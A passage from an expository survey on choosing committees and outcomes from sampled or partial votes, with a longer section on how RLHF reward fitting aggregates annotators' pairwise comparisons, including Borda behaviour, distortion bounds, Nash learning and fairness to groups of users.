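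The estimates must also be accurate for whichever of the many possible committees the council picks, so adaptations of standard rules use samples of order k⁵ log m for m options. Kehne's rule reduces this to k⁴ log m, apart from smaller factors, and achieves EJR+, which is stronger than EJR. Some elections require at least k³ ballots even for JR. With ten places, k³ is 1,000 people and k⁴ is 10,000, before constants and logarithms.

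If the council promises the population the Droop version of JR, no sample size is enough, because a group's true size can be arbitrarily close to the limit and the criterion leaves no margin. Relaxing the criterion helps. Kehne cites a result by Chen and co-authors for a related criterion, under which about k/ε² people are enough if a group needs an extra share ε of the population before it can object. For ten places, requiring 15% instead of 10% gives 4,000 people, again before constants and logarithms.

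### Arrow's theorem with a random sample

In Qiu's model of representative social choice, the council uses its sample of views on single issues to choose from a fixed list of packages, each of which settles every issue. For yes-or-no issues, it can pick the package that agrees with the most sampled answers. Qiu shows that if the sample measures every package's support to within ε, the chosen package's true support is within 2ε of the best package's. This is because the sample can overstate support for the chosen package by at most ε and understate support for the best package by at most ε.

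A more flexible list of packages requires a larger sample. If the list contains every combination of answers to 50 issues, some package will probably, by chance, fit a small sample better than it fits the population. For issues with N options each, Qiu proves a similar guarantee for rules that score each package by its agreement with people's rankings. The required sample size grows in proportion to the number of issues times N log N.

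A large sample doesn't get around Arrow's theorem, however. Qiu restates its conditions to hold with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how the population ranks those two. It must also converge on one order for any two options, unless the population is evenly split between them. This excludes adopting one random respondent's ranking, which remains unpredictable however many people answer. If an issue has at least three options and every combination of rankings is allowed, no rule meets all three conditions. The theorem needs no separate condition against dictators, because the sample doesn't identify individuals.

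When the issues are linked, the impossibility depends on how the links restrict the packages. Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. The jury considers it unfair to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. For the smaller burglary, moving a milder sentence above a harsher one never breaks this principle, but moving a harsher one above a milder one can. The changes that are always allowed therefore run only from prison towards acquittal. The third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge, so every change is allowed and the allowed changes form a loop: acquittal above community service, community service above prison, and prison above acquittal. One issue with such a loop is enough for the impossibility, and Qiu proves that, in a precise sense, such a loop is also necessary.

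### What short questions miss

The council also has to decide what to ask each person. Short questions are easy to answer, but the answers may not reveal how people rank all the options. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare two populations that rank three options. In one, all six rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people have one ranking and half have its exact reverse. If the council asks only for comparisons of two options, every comparison splits evenly in both populations. If it asks for people's favourite of all three, each option gets a third of the answers in the first population, while in the second, two options get half each and the middle one gets none.

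Asking each person a longer question also reduces the number of people needed. Suppose the council wants to know, for every set of three options out of ten, how often each of the three is the favourite, to within 5 points and with 95% confidence. There are 120 such sets. If each person judges only one set, which takes two comparisons, Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula requires about 230,000 people. If each person ranks all ten options, which takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, 1,915 people are enough, because each ranking gives an answer for every set.

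Approval votes on a few comments at a time have the same weakness, and Halpern and colleagues show how seriously it can harm fair representation. Suppose the council chooses two of 197 comments, only three of which have any support, and people answer questions about two comments at a time.

| Voters | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | approve | – | – |
| Other half | – | approve | approve |

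The quota is half the voters, so JR requires the council to choose A, together with B or C. But all three comments have 50% support, so the council can't tell which is A unless some question includes two of them. If it picks two of the three at random, it leaves A out a third of the time.

There are 19,306 possible pairs of comments. If the council fixes 1,072 of them in advance, the chance that these include one of the three useful pairs is at most 1/6. The council therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, even if the entire population answers every question. If it can choose questions as it goes, it needs about 100 questions, because it can first find the three comments with support and then ask about them in pairs.

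Larger committees allow more elaborate versions of this trap. For six places, Halpern and colleagues construct seven comments that look identical even to someone who knows how people voted on every pair. To tell them apart, the council would have to ask about three comments at a time, and 197 comments contain more than 1.2 million sets of three. A computer search for such patterns led to their strongest result. For some committee sizes, any method that fixes its questions in advance needs on the order of m¹¹ questions to achieve JR with reasonable probability. For 197 comments, m¹¹ is about 10²⁵. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, even though real opinions are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

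### Choosing questions as votes arrive

The Taiwanese ride-sharing discussion on Polis, with its 197 comments and about 10.6 votes per participant, is the kind of case that Halpern and colleagues have in mind. Their adaptive method starts with any k comments and improves the selection by swaps that raise its PAV score. With ten places and 20 votes per person, each round works as follows:

1. The platform prepares 19 lists. Each contains the ten currently selected comments and up to ten others, so that every comment is on some list.
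2. It shows each list to a new group of randomly chosen participants.
3. For every unselected comment, it estimates how much adding that comment would raise the average PAV score.
4. If no comment would add 1/k or more, the process stops. Otherwise the platform adds the best one and removes the selected comment whose loss matters least.

Every list includes the current selection because the value of a new comment depends on what its supporters already have. The fixed questions in the example did not collect this information about overlaps.

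As with PAV, the stopping condition guarantees EJR because if a group had an unmet claim, some comment would still add at least 1/k. The process must also end, since each swap raises the average score by at least 1/k² and the score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For ten places, this allows at most 292 swaps if the estimates are exact.

The platform needs far fewer participants if it accepts α-EJR with α below 1, which means that a group must be larger to make the same claim. With α = 1/2, the platform continues only while some comment would add at least 2/k. The loss from removing a comment is then much smaller than the gain from adding one, so the net improvement from each swap is of order 1/k instead of 1/k². This reduces the number of swaps by a factor of order k, to at most 24 in the example. It also allows the estimates to be k times less precise, which cuts the number of people per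 estimate by a factor of k². Together, these changes reduce the number of participants from order k⁶ to order k³, with the other factors unchanged.

The guarantees are still far from practical. For 197 comments, ten places, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula of Halpern and colleagues gives about 600 billion participants for full EJR and 350 million for α = 1/2. The theorem is useful for showing how the required number of participants grows, which is nearly in proportion to the number of comments, but the council can't use it to decide how many people to recruit.

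Maximising coverage, the number of people who approve at least one selected comment, is a less demanding aim and needs fewer participants. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, add comments one at a time, each time choosing the one that seems to be approved by the most people who approve none of those already selected. Their formula requires about 97,000 participants to guarantee at least 57% of the best possible coverage in the same setting. With adaptive questions, the number of votes needed is again lower, roughly proportional to m, compared with at least order m² for questions fixed in advance.

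Lindeboom and colleagues also consider careless answers. If each vote has a small chance of being wrong, their worst-case guarantee requires roughly as many votes as asking everyone about every comment. Results were better than this in their tests on Polis and artificial data, even when votes were both incomplete and inaccurate.

### Tests on Polis and Reddit

Halpern and colleagues ran simulations on 13 Polis datasets, with as many people as real discussions attract. The datasets have between 87 and 1,000 voters and between 31 and 1,719 comments, so 20 votes per person covered between 1% and 65% of the comments. They tested committees of five, seven and ten comments on each dataset, which made 39 problems. They had to infer missing votes because the adaptive method can ask for votes that nobody cast in the original discussion. They also removed comments that more than 60% of people approved,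 since choosing a few of those would make EJR trivial to satisfy.

The basic method often failed to reach the full guarantee with so few participants. The results in the first section, full EJR in 83% of cases and at least 0.75-EJR in all, come from a refined version. This version reuses earlier votes, shows promising comments to more people and makes a swap as soon as the evidence seems sufficient. The figures may understate its success, because the researchers tested for EJR with the stopping condition, and a committee can fail that condition and still satisfy EJR.

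Two features of the experiment make the results less certain. The inferred votes may follow simpler patterns than real opinions do, which would make the task easier. The experiment also used margins of error tuned on separate data for the refined method, instead of the wider margins the theory requires, so the tested version has no proven guarantee.

Simple approval counting did "surprisingly well" for a rule that ignores minorities, but even with access to every vote, it fell short of the full guarantee in 38% of the Polis cases. The contrast was clearer in the Reddit data, which combined votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one. There were 608 voters, and the methods chose ten of 2,135 comments.

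| | Approval counting, all votes | PAV swaps, all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who approve at least seven chosen comments | about 60% | about 40% |
| Voters who approve at most one | about 25% | less than 10% |

Approval counting reached only 0.68 of the guarantee. The refined adaptive method came close to the full guarantee and produced a distribution similar to that of PAV swaps, although it used less than 1% of each person's votes.

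### Opinions along a line

Far fewer questions are enough if opinions have a known structure. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) place candidates on a line, such as a left–right scale, and assume that each voter approves every candidate between two points. They also assume that the line consists of separate segments, such as parties, and that each voter's two end points are drawn at random from a known distribution within one segment.

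The council can ask whether a voter approves a particular candidate, or whether everyone the voter approves lies between two given positions. Once it finds one approved candidate, it can locate each end of the voter's approval interval by repeatedly halving the remaining range. With m candidates, learning a complete ballot takes on the order of log m questions on average, so multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand adds only a modest number of questions.

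For PJR+, a slightly weaker criterion, the average number of questions per voter doesn't depend on the number of candidates. PJR+ requires that if all members of a group the size of ℓ quotas approve the same unchosen candidate, they together approve at least ℓ chosen ones. Springham and colleagues use the known distribution to guess a committee that is spread evenly across each segment. They then check the guess by asking each voter on the order of log(σk) questions, where σ is the number of segments and k the number of places. If the check fails, they collect complete ballots and use an existing rule. The check rarely fails when there are many voters, and the committee satisfies PJR+ in either case.

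The drawback is that the council must know a good deal before it starts. Springham and colleagues cite research suggesting that political opinions in the United Kingdom have about ten dimensions, and leave open whether their results extend beyond one dimension.

### The core from partial votes

In this one-dimensional model, the council can also find a committee in the core, because it learns every ballot completely and fast algorithms exist for such ballots. Becker and colleagues prove their theorem for all approval ballots, but only with complete information about every voter.

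A short calculation extends their theorem to a random sample of people who each judge every option. The council chooses a committee in the core for the sampled voters with the Droop quota, which Becker and colleagues' algorithm can find quickly. Then at most a share t/(k+1) of the sample prefers any given set of t options to this committee. An objection succeeds in the population only if at least a share t/k prefers it, so the sample would have to understate the objectors' support by at least t/(k(k+1)). This is unlikely if the sample is large. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every possible committee and objection, about 277,000 complete ballots are enough to choose ten of 197 comments with 95% confidence. The number of ballots needed grows like k⁵ log m, as it does for the standard rules that Kehne adapts to achieve JR.

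These proofs do not guarantee the exact core when each person votes on only a few comments. The score that Becker and colleagues use depends only on votes for the committee's members, and judging a swap requires votes on one further comment, so the lists that Halpern and colleagues use would collect the right information. But a proof would still have to show how precise the estimates must be, since errors in the votes also change the payments on which the existing proof relies. For unrestricted approval ballots, the available guarantees from short lists are for weaker criteria such as EJR.

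### Stopping once the winner is certain

Similarly, a single winner can often be chosen from rankings without asking everyone for a full ranking. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) let the council ask a person for their favourite option, then their next favourite, and so on. They compare the number of questions the council asks with the fewest that someone who already knew all the rankings would need to ask to prove the result. The worst-case ratio of the first number to the second is called the competitive ratio.

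| Rule | Best competitive ratio for m options |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 |
| One point for each of a voter's top k options (k at least 2) | k |
| Borda | at least 3, at most order √m |
| Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner | order m |

Under plurality, nobody can be certain of the result until at least half the voters have named a favourite, so asking everyone takes at most twice as many questions as necessary. For rules that elect Condorcet winners, every method of choosing questions will, in some elections, ask for nearly full rankings when a few well-chosen questions would have been enough.

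Under Borda, it helps to stop questioning people whose remaining answers can't affect the result. Suppose half of a large group rank A first and B second, and the other half rank them the other way round. One further person puts both at the bottom, with A above B. After everyone has named their top two options, only A and B can win. Continuing to question everyone would produce thousands of useless answers before the last person's ranking decided between A and B, whereas skipping those who have already ranked both leaves only one person to question.

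Shah and Yu tested this method on thousands of real sets of rankings. It typically needed about twice the minimum number of questions, even for rules with poor worst-case ratios. Unlike the sampling methods, it identifies the winner with certainty, but the council must be able to reach every voter.

### When early voters influence later questions

An adaptive method lets the people who arrive first influence what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a reason to fix the questions in advance. Adaptivity also affects anonymity, since the same ballots in a different order may lead to a different selection. If people arrive in random order, everyone has the same chance of being early, but on a real platform the first to arrive may be the most committed or the best organised.

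The harm this does depends on the method. The basic version asks new people about every comment in each round, so an unrepresentative first group can send the method in a poor direction but can't keep a comment off the lists. The refined version is more vulnerable because it reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often. A comment with 55% support has a one in ten chance of getting three or fewer approvals from its first ten voters. Wide margins of error would allow for this, but the tuned margins in the experiments may not. A coordinated group could also arrive early and reject its rivals' comments so that fewer people see them.

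Late comments are at a disadvantage because too few participants may remain to vote on them. Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions, which Polis has used before. They also suggest that two methods could each choose some of the comments on the lists. A council could, for example, fill part of every list at random, so that no comment depends entirely on its early votes.

The council can also check the final selection with people who had no part in making it. Suppose it shows the ten chosen comments to 2,050 new people drawn at random, and fewer than 7% of them approve none of the ten. The council can then be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the population approve none, and so that no group is large enough to have an unmet claim under JR, whatever people think of the other 187 comments. This test doesn't depend on how the council chose the comments or who voted first,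 but it does require the new people to answer, because those who approve none of the ten may be the least inclined to reply.

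## What one or two comparisons per person reveal

A company that trains an AI assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback usually knows less about each person than the council does. Its annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one. Each of the many annotators compares only a few pairs, and the company often keeps no record of who made which choice. The company then fits a reward model to these choices, which gives every answer a single score, and trains the assistant to favour answers with high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. When annotators disagree, the scores determine whose preferences prevail, so fitting the reward model works as a voting rule.

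### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose answer y over answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) is the logistic function. The model predicts that people choose y 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if y scores 1 higher, and 95% if y scores 3 higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

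If people disagree, there may be no scores that match every observed split. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then rank answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random. The result holds for a single prompt if the company knows the true split for every pair, lets each answer have any score, and draws both answers in a comparison independently from the same source.

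To see why, let P be the share of people who choose y over z, and let t = r(y) − r(z) be y's lead in score. This pair contributes P log σ(t) + (1 − P) log σ(−t) to the log-likelihood. As t rises, the contribution changes at the rate P − σ(t), the observed share minus the predicted share. At the best fit, no small change in y's score can raise the likelihood, so these differences must average zero over all of y's opponents. So y's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over random opponents z, which is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

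Suppose a user asks whether a town should close its main street to cars. Answer a recommends closing it, b lists arguments on both sides, and c is a wordier version of b. Sixty annotators prefer a to b and b to c, while 40 prefer b to c and c to a. The company has annotators compare each pair equally often.

| Answer | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
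| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Answer b gets the highest score, although 60% of the annotators like a best. The fitted model even predicts that 58% prefer b to a. This result is defensible because b is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability. But b leads only because of the comparisons with c, which is nobody's first choice, and without c, answer a wins by 60 to 40.

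Paraphrases can also change the result. If the company adds three paraphrases of a, and people choose evenly among the four versions, a wins 54% of its comparisons and b only 52%, so a comes first again. Ariel Procaccia and co-authors proposed giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the company must then decide how to measure similarity. Many developers instead replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which selects a here but treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one.

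### Scores that reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, so free scores never reverse a unanimous preference. But a practical reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the text, using a limited number of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the fitted score can then reverse a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers scores that are linear in the features, for Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods. It applies even if the company knows everyone's choice on every pair.

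Suppose answers differ only in formality and accuracy. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer more formal answers and 40 prefer less formal ones. Everyone values accuracy, but only enough to decide between equally formal answers.

| Answer | Formality | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 0 | 0.434 |
| X | 4 | 1 | 0.211 |
| Y | 4 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | −0.136 |

All 100 annotators prefer X to Y, but Y has the higher score. Every other pair splits 60 to 40, whether the answers differ in formality by one point or by five. A linear score cannot reproduce this pattern because it counts a four-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap. The best fit gives formality a small weight of 0.087. It gives accuracy a negative weight of −0.136 because 60% still prefer W, the least accurate answer, to X and to Y. The unanimous choice between X and Y has little influence on the fit because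 the two answers are similar.

The failure can still occur with more flexible scores, even though they could fit these four answers better. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. The voters in that paper are principles instead of people, so an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher score. The paper proposes choosing the comparisons more carefully, which would let developers keep their usual fitting methods. Another remedy is to change the rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) credits Ge, Halpern and colleagues with a linear method based on the Copeland rule that respects unanimous and majority preferences.

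These theorems prove that reversals can happen, but not how often. Perfect unanimity is rare, and developers often train the features together with the score. But the reversal in the example occurs even without noise, missing votes or dishonesty, so collecting more data of the same kind would not correct it.

### What an even split can hide

An even split between two answers may come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people who are all indifferent. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

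The company therefore cannot tell which answer is more divisive. The earlier option y gives everyone a utility of 2, while y′ gives half the people 3 and the rest 1, so people split evenly between them. They would also split evenly if the utilities of the two options were swapped. Any method that uses only single comparisons must treat these two cases alike, so it cannot favour the less divisive answer in both.

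Asking the same person a second question can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose answers can be either formal or casual and either long or short, and people care equally about both features. The table shows the utilities for each half of two possible populations.

| Population | Half the people want | The other half want | Utilities of a formal, long answer | Utilities of a formal, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
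| 1 | formal and long | casual and short | 1.4 and −1.4 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | formal and short | casual and long | 0 and 0 | 1.4 and −1.4 |

Any single comparison splits both populations evenly, if people toss a coin when they are indifferent. A company that wanted to avoid dividing its users would give formal, short answers to population 1 and formal, long answers to population 2. It can tell the populations apart by asking each person to choose between formal and casual answers, and also between long and short ones. Everyone who chooses "formal" also chooses "long" in population 1 and "short" in population 2.

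### What can be learned when utilities are linear

Ge and colleagues (2026) prove general results of this kind for linear utilities, where a person's utility for an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it.

One comparison per person reveals average utility in their model. We can picture each comparison as an arrow in the space of features, pointing from the rejected answer to the chosen one. If the company picks the directions of its comparisons uniformly at random, the arrows a person could produce are spread evenly around that person's list of weights. The average arrow points in the same direction as the weights and has the same length for everyone. So if the company averages one arrow from each of many people, it gets the population's average weights up to a known factor. An answer's average utility depends only on these average weights.

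The spread of utilities depends on how the weights vary together, which cannot be determined from one arrow per person. Two comparisons per person are enough, because the company can multiply each person's two arrows before averaging. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person also identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. Their proof uses moments, which are averages of products of weights and together determine the distribution. Single comparisons already determine every moment with an odd number of factors. A product with an even number of factors can be split into two products that each have an odd number, and pairs of answers from the same person determine the average of the two multiplied together.

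A single graded comparison per person can also be enough. Suppose the company asks people whether they strongly prefer a formal, short answer to a casual, long one. Nobody in population 1 does, but half of the people in population 2 do. Ge and colleagues prove that one such question identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold at which people start to call a preference strong.

These results rest on several assumptions:

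- Utilities are linear in features that the company already knows.
- The company can find a pair of answers that differ in any direction it chooses. For graded questions, it must also control how far apart they are.
- Everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.
- People answer according to their utilities without error, although the results for two or more comparisons extend to random errors such as those in the Bradley–Terry model.
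- The company can keep drawing new people at random and, for two comparisons, knows which answers came from the same person.

The number of people needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision. But a company that already has a dataset may not be able to use these methods, because it did not choose the questions this way or record which answers came from the same person.

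### When the average itself is hidden

The assumption of equal strength matters most. Without it, even average utility can be impossible to learn from one comparison per person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which every user assigns answer y₁ a utility of 0.5. For answer y₂, 90% of users assign a utility of 1, and the other 10%, who find it offensive, assign −10. The average utility is therefore 0.5 for y₁ and −0.1 for y₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, 56% of choices favour y₂, so y₂ also gets the higher fitted score. The company would see the same 56% if every user preferred y₂ by 0.24, in which case y₂ would be better on average.

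The offended users have little effect because the logistic function levels off. They already choose y₁ almost every time, so making y₂ ten times as offensive to them would hardly change the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this as a problem of weights. If features are linear and the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, standard fitting recovers an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% certain, so people who are more certain count for less.

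Aouad and colleagues propose fitting scores differently, by counting only how many choices the scores predict correctly and ignoring how confident the predictions are. If utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average, the majority on every pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility, and this method recovers the correct order. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the personas' tastes were not assumed to be symmetric. But it would not help the offended 10%, because they make the distribution lopsided and the majority still prefers y₂.

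Another option is to ask someone the same comparison several times. If their answers were independent, how often they chose each option would reveal the size of the utility difference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions this takes. In practice, people may remember their previous answer and repeat it, in which case asking again adds no information.

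### How much average utility a company must risk

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much is lost because this information is missing. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who gives one answer a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

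If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

however many people take part. At β = 5 this is about 2.53.

To see why, suppose 19.9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People in the small group almost always choose the special answer, and people in the large group choose it 38% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so with a thousand answers, the company can find the special one only by luck. The special answer's average utility is 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.48. As the large group's value of 0.1 is reduced toward 0, with the group sizes adjusted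 to keep every comparison even, the ratio approaches 2.53.

A method can attain this limit, and the proof needs only two straight lines. Let v = u(x) − u(y), which lies between −1 and 1. The curve σ(βv) − 1/2 passes through zero with slope β/4. A line from there to the end of the curve at v = 1 has a smaller slope, s = σ(β) − 1/2. The curve flattens away from the centre, so it always lies between the two lines. It is below the steeper line when v is positive and below the shallower one when v is negative. In both cases,

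σ(βv) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·u(x) − s·u(y),

because using the larger slope for the term that is added and the smaller slope for the term that is subtracted can only increase the right-hand side. Averaging over everyone gives the same inequality for the share of people who choose x over y and the average utilities of x and y.

Now suppose people choose the assistant's answers over those of the best possible assistant at least half the time. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best average utility is at most (β/4)/s times what the assistant achieves. This factor equals the formula above, and at β = 5 it is 1.25/0.493, or 2.53.

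### Nash learning and standard reward fitting

Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method that aims for this property. Two versions of the assistant play the game behind maximal lotteries, with answers as the options and no scores. At equilibrium, people choose the assistant's answers at least half the time against any permitted rival. Limiting how far the assistant may drift from its original behaviour does not weaken this guarantee, because the best permitted assistant is one of the permitted rivals. Developers can only approximate the equilibrium, usually by training the assistant against versions of itself.

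Standard reward fitting has weaker guarantees. The table shows the results of Gölz and colleagues for β = 5.

| Setting | Worst case for Nash learning | Worst case for standard reward fitting |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| Limited drift | 2.53 | grows at least exponentially with β |
| Non-independent choice of the two answers in a pair | 2.53 | no limit |

A limit on drift causes trouble when most comparisons involve an answer the assistant can hardly ever give. Suppose nearly everyone loves answer c, likes a slightly and dislikes b, while a tiny minority loves b and nothing else. The company mostly compares a and b with c. Both usually lose, but b can win slightly more often because of the minority, so it gets a higher score than a. If the original assistant almost never gives answer c, the limit on drift leaves only a and b, and training favours b.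 In an example with β = 10, based on the construction of Gölz and colleagues, a's average utility is about 220 times b's.

The distortion can be unlimited if the company mostly compares neighbouring answers in a sequence. Suppose three equal groups each value the first answer at 1/3. One group values the second answer at 0, and the other two value it at 0.488. At β = 5, people choose the second answer over the first 50.9% of the time, although its average utility is lower, at 0.325. Each later answer takes everything from the group that has the most and gives the other two less in total than that group lost. Each answer narrowly beats the one before it, so the fitted scores keep rising while average utility falls towards zero.

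This result is a reason for caution about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same kind of score to users' votes between pairs of language models. It compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues do not show that its rankings are wrong in practice. They also leave open how well standard fitting does when the compared answers come from the model being trained, which would rule out the mismatch in the example with answer c.

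These guarantees weaken as people choose more consistently, since the limit is close to β/2 when β is large. Only small inconsistencies in people's choices show how strongly they feel. When someone always chooses the answer they prefer, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one, as in rankings.

### Annotators who are torn

The guarantees therefore depend on why people answer inconsistently. At β = 5, someone who chooses one answer 60% of the time is taken to value it only 0.08 more than the other. But people also hesitate when they have strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast two choices about whom or what a runaway trolley should hit. Someone may be indifferent between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, but deeply conflicted between their mother and a thousand strangers. If forced to choose,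 they may answer both questions arbitrarily.

Flanigan and Si model each person as having several priorities and add up the reasons for each option separately. Someone is indifferent if they have little reason to choose either option, and conflicted if the reasons for both are strong and similar. In their simulations, forcing conflicted people to choose caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

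The right response to a split also depends on its cause. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) simulates three populations with identical distributions of anonymous choices. The best response is to average out noise in one population, to personalise answers in another, and to ask for more information in the third. To tell these cases apart, the company must question the same annotators more than once to measure lasting disagreement, and let people abstain to measure indecision.

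Flanigan and Si prove that no number of comparisons between single cases can reveal some priorities. For example, suppose someone wants Ann and Ben to receive one parcel each. If a survey asks who should get the first parcel, the right answer depends on who gets the second. Over all the possibilities, the reasons for choosing Ann and Ben balance exactly, so the answers don't reveal this priority. Similarly, an annotator who wants an assistant to treat supporters of rival parties alike cannot express this by comparing two answers to one supporter's question.

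### Whether average utility is the right target

Aouad and colleagues justify average utility with Harsanyi's theorem, so objections to the theorem's premises also apply to their argument. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends their analysis to groups of users.

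A method can have a good guarantee for average utility and still seriously harm a minority. In the example with the offensive answer, 56% of choices favour y₂, so Nash learning always selects it if these are the only two answers and there is no limit on drift. Applying the distortion guarantee requires rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1, which makes the averages 0.95 for y₁ and 0.90 for y₂, a distortion of only 1.06. Nash learning does very well by this measure, even though a tenth of the users always get an answer that offends them.

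The company could detect this problem by asking people whether they strongly preferred one of the answers. About 10% would say they strongly preferred y₁, and few or none would say so for y₂. The company could then decide whether a slight benefit to 90% justifies offending the other 10%. But annotators who know that strong preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate.

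## Fairness to groups of users of a shared system

If a company knew which 10% of its users found an answer offensive, it could give them a different one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much this can help with an example in which half of the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same lottery over the two, produces an average utility of 1/2 whatever the probabilities, while giving each half the answer it likes raises the average to 1.

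Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A street is either closed or open, and how a self-driving car balances its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians affects people who never chose the car. In such cases a group can only influence the shared rule. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect minorities when a society decides which options to permit. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if every member disapproves of it and prefers more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. For example, if 30% of people rank ten options identically and disapprove of most of them, they can block the two they like least.

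Even where a system can give each group a separate answer, doing so can do harm. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one AI source of political information that everyone trusts is better than several conflicting sources, each trusted by a rival group. Sometimes a company also can't tell which group a user belongs to, or users don't want it to know.

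### Four criteria for the same choice

Suppose users ask an assistant whether towns should close their main streets to cars, which 70% of the users support and 30% oppose. The opponents distrust AI and get little from any answer. A side's approval is the share of its members who approve of the answer.

| Answer | Supporters' utility | Opponents' utility | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
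|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for closure | 1.0 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| Gives both sides | 0.7 | 0.3 | 65% | 60% |
| Argues against closure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% | 70% |

Average utility is highest if the assistant always argues for closure. Researchers have proposed at least four other aims:

- **Worst-off group.** Make the lowest average utility of any group as high as possible.
- **Proportional influence.** Give each group's favourite answer with a probability equal to the group's share of users.
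- **Equal approval.** Set aside any answer that another beats on one side's approval without losing any on the other's. Of the rest, choose the one that both sides approve of most equally.
- **Own best.** Bring every group as close as possible, in percentage terms, to the utility it would get from the best fixed lottery for that group alone.

| Aim | What the assistant does | Supporters' utility | Opponents' utility | Average |
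|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | always argues for | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Worst-off group | both sides 1/3, against 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Proportional influence | for 70%, against 30% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Equal approval | always gives both sides | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Own best, one lottery | both sides 94%, for 6% | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Own best, separate answers | gives each group its favourite | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

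Compared with always giving both sides, helping the worst-off group takes 0.33 from the supporters and gives the opponents only 0.07, because no answer is worth more than 0.4 to the opponents. Comparing each group with its own best result avoids this, since it doesn't penalize the assistant for the opponents being hard to please. Whether that is fair depends on why they are hard to please. If the assistant were bad at writing in their language, 0.4 would be too low a standard.

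### Helping the worst-off group

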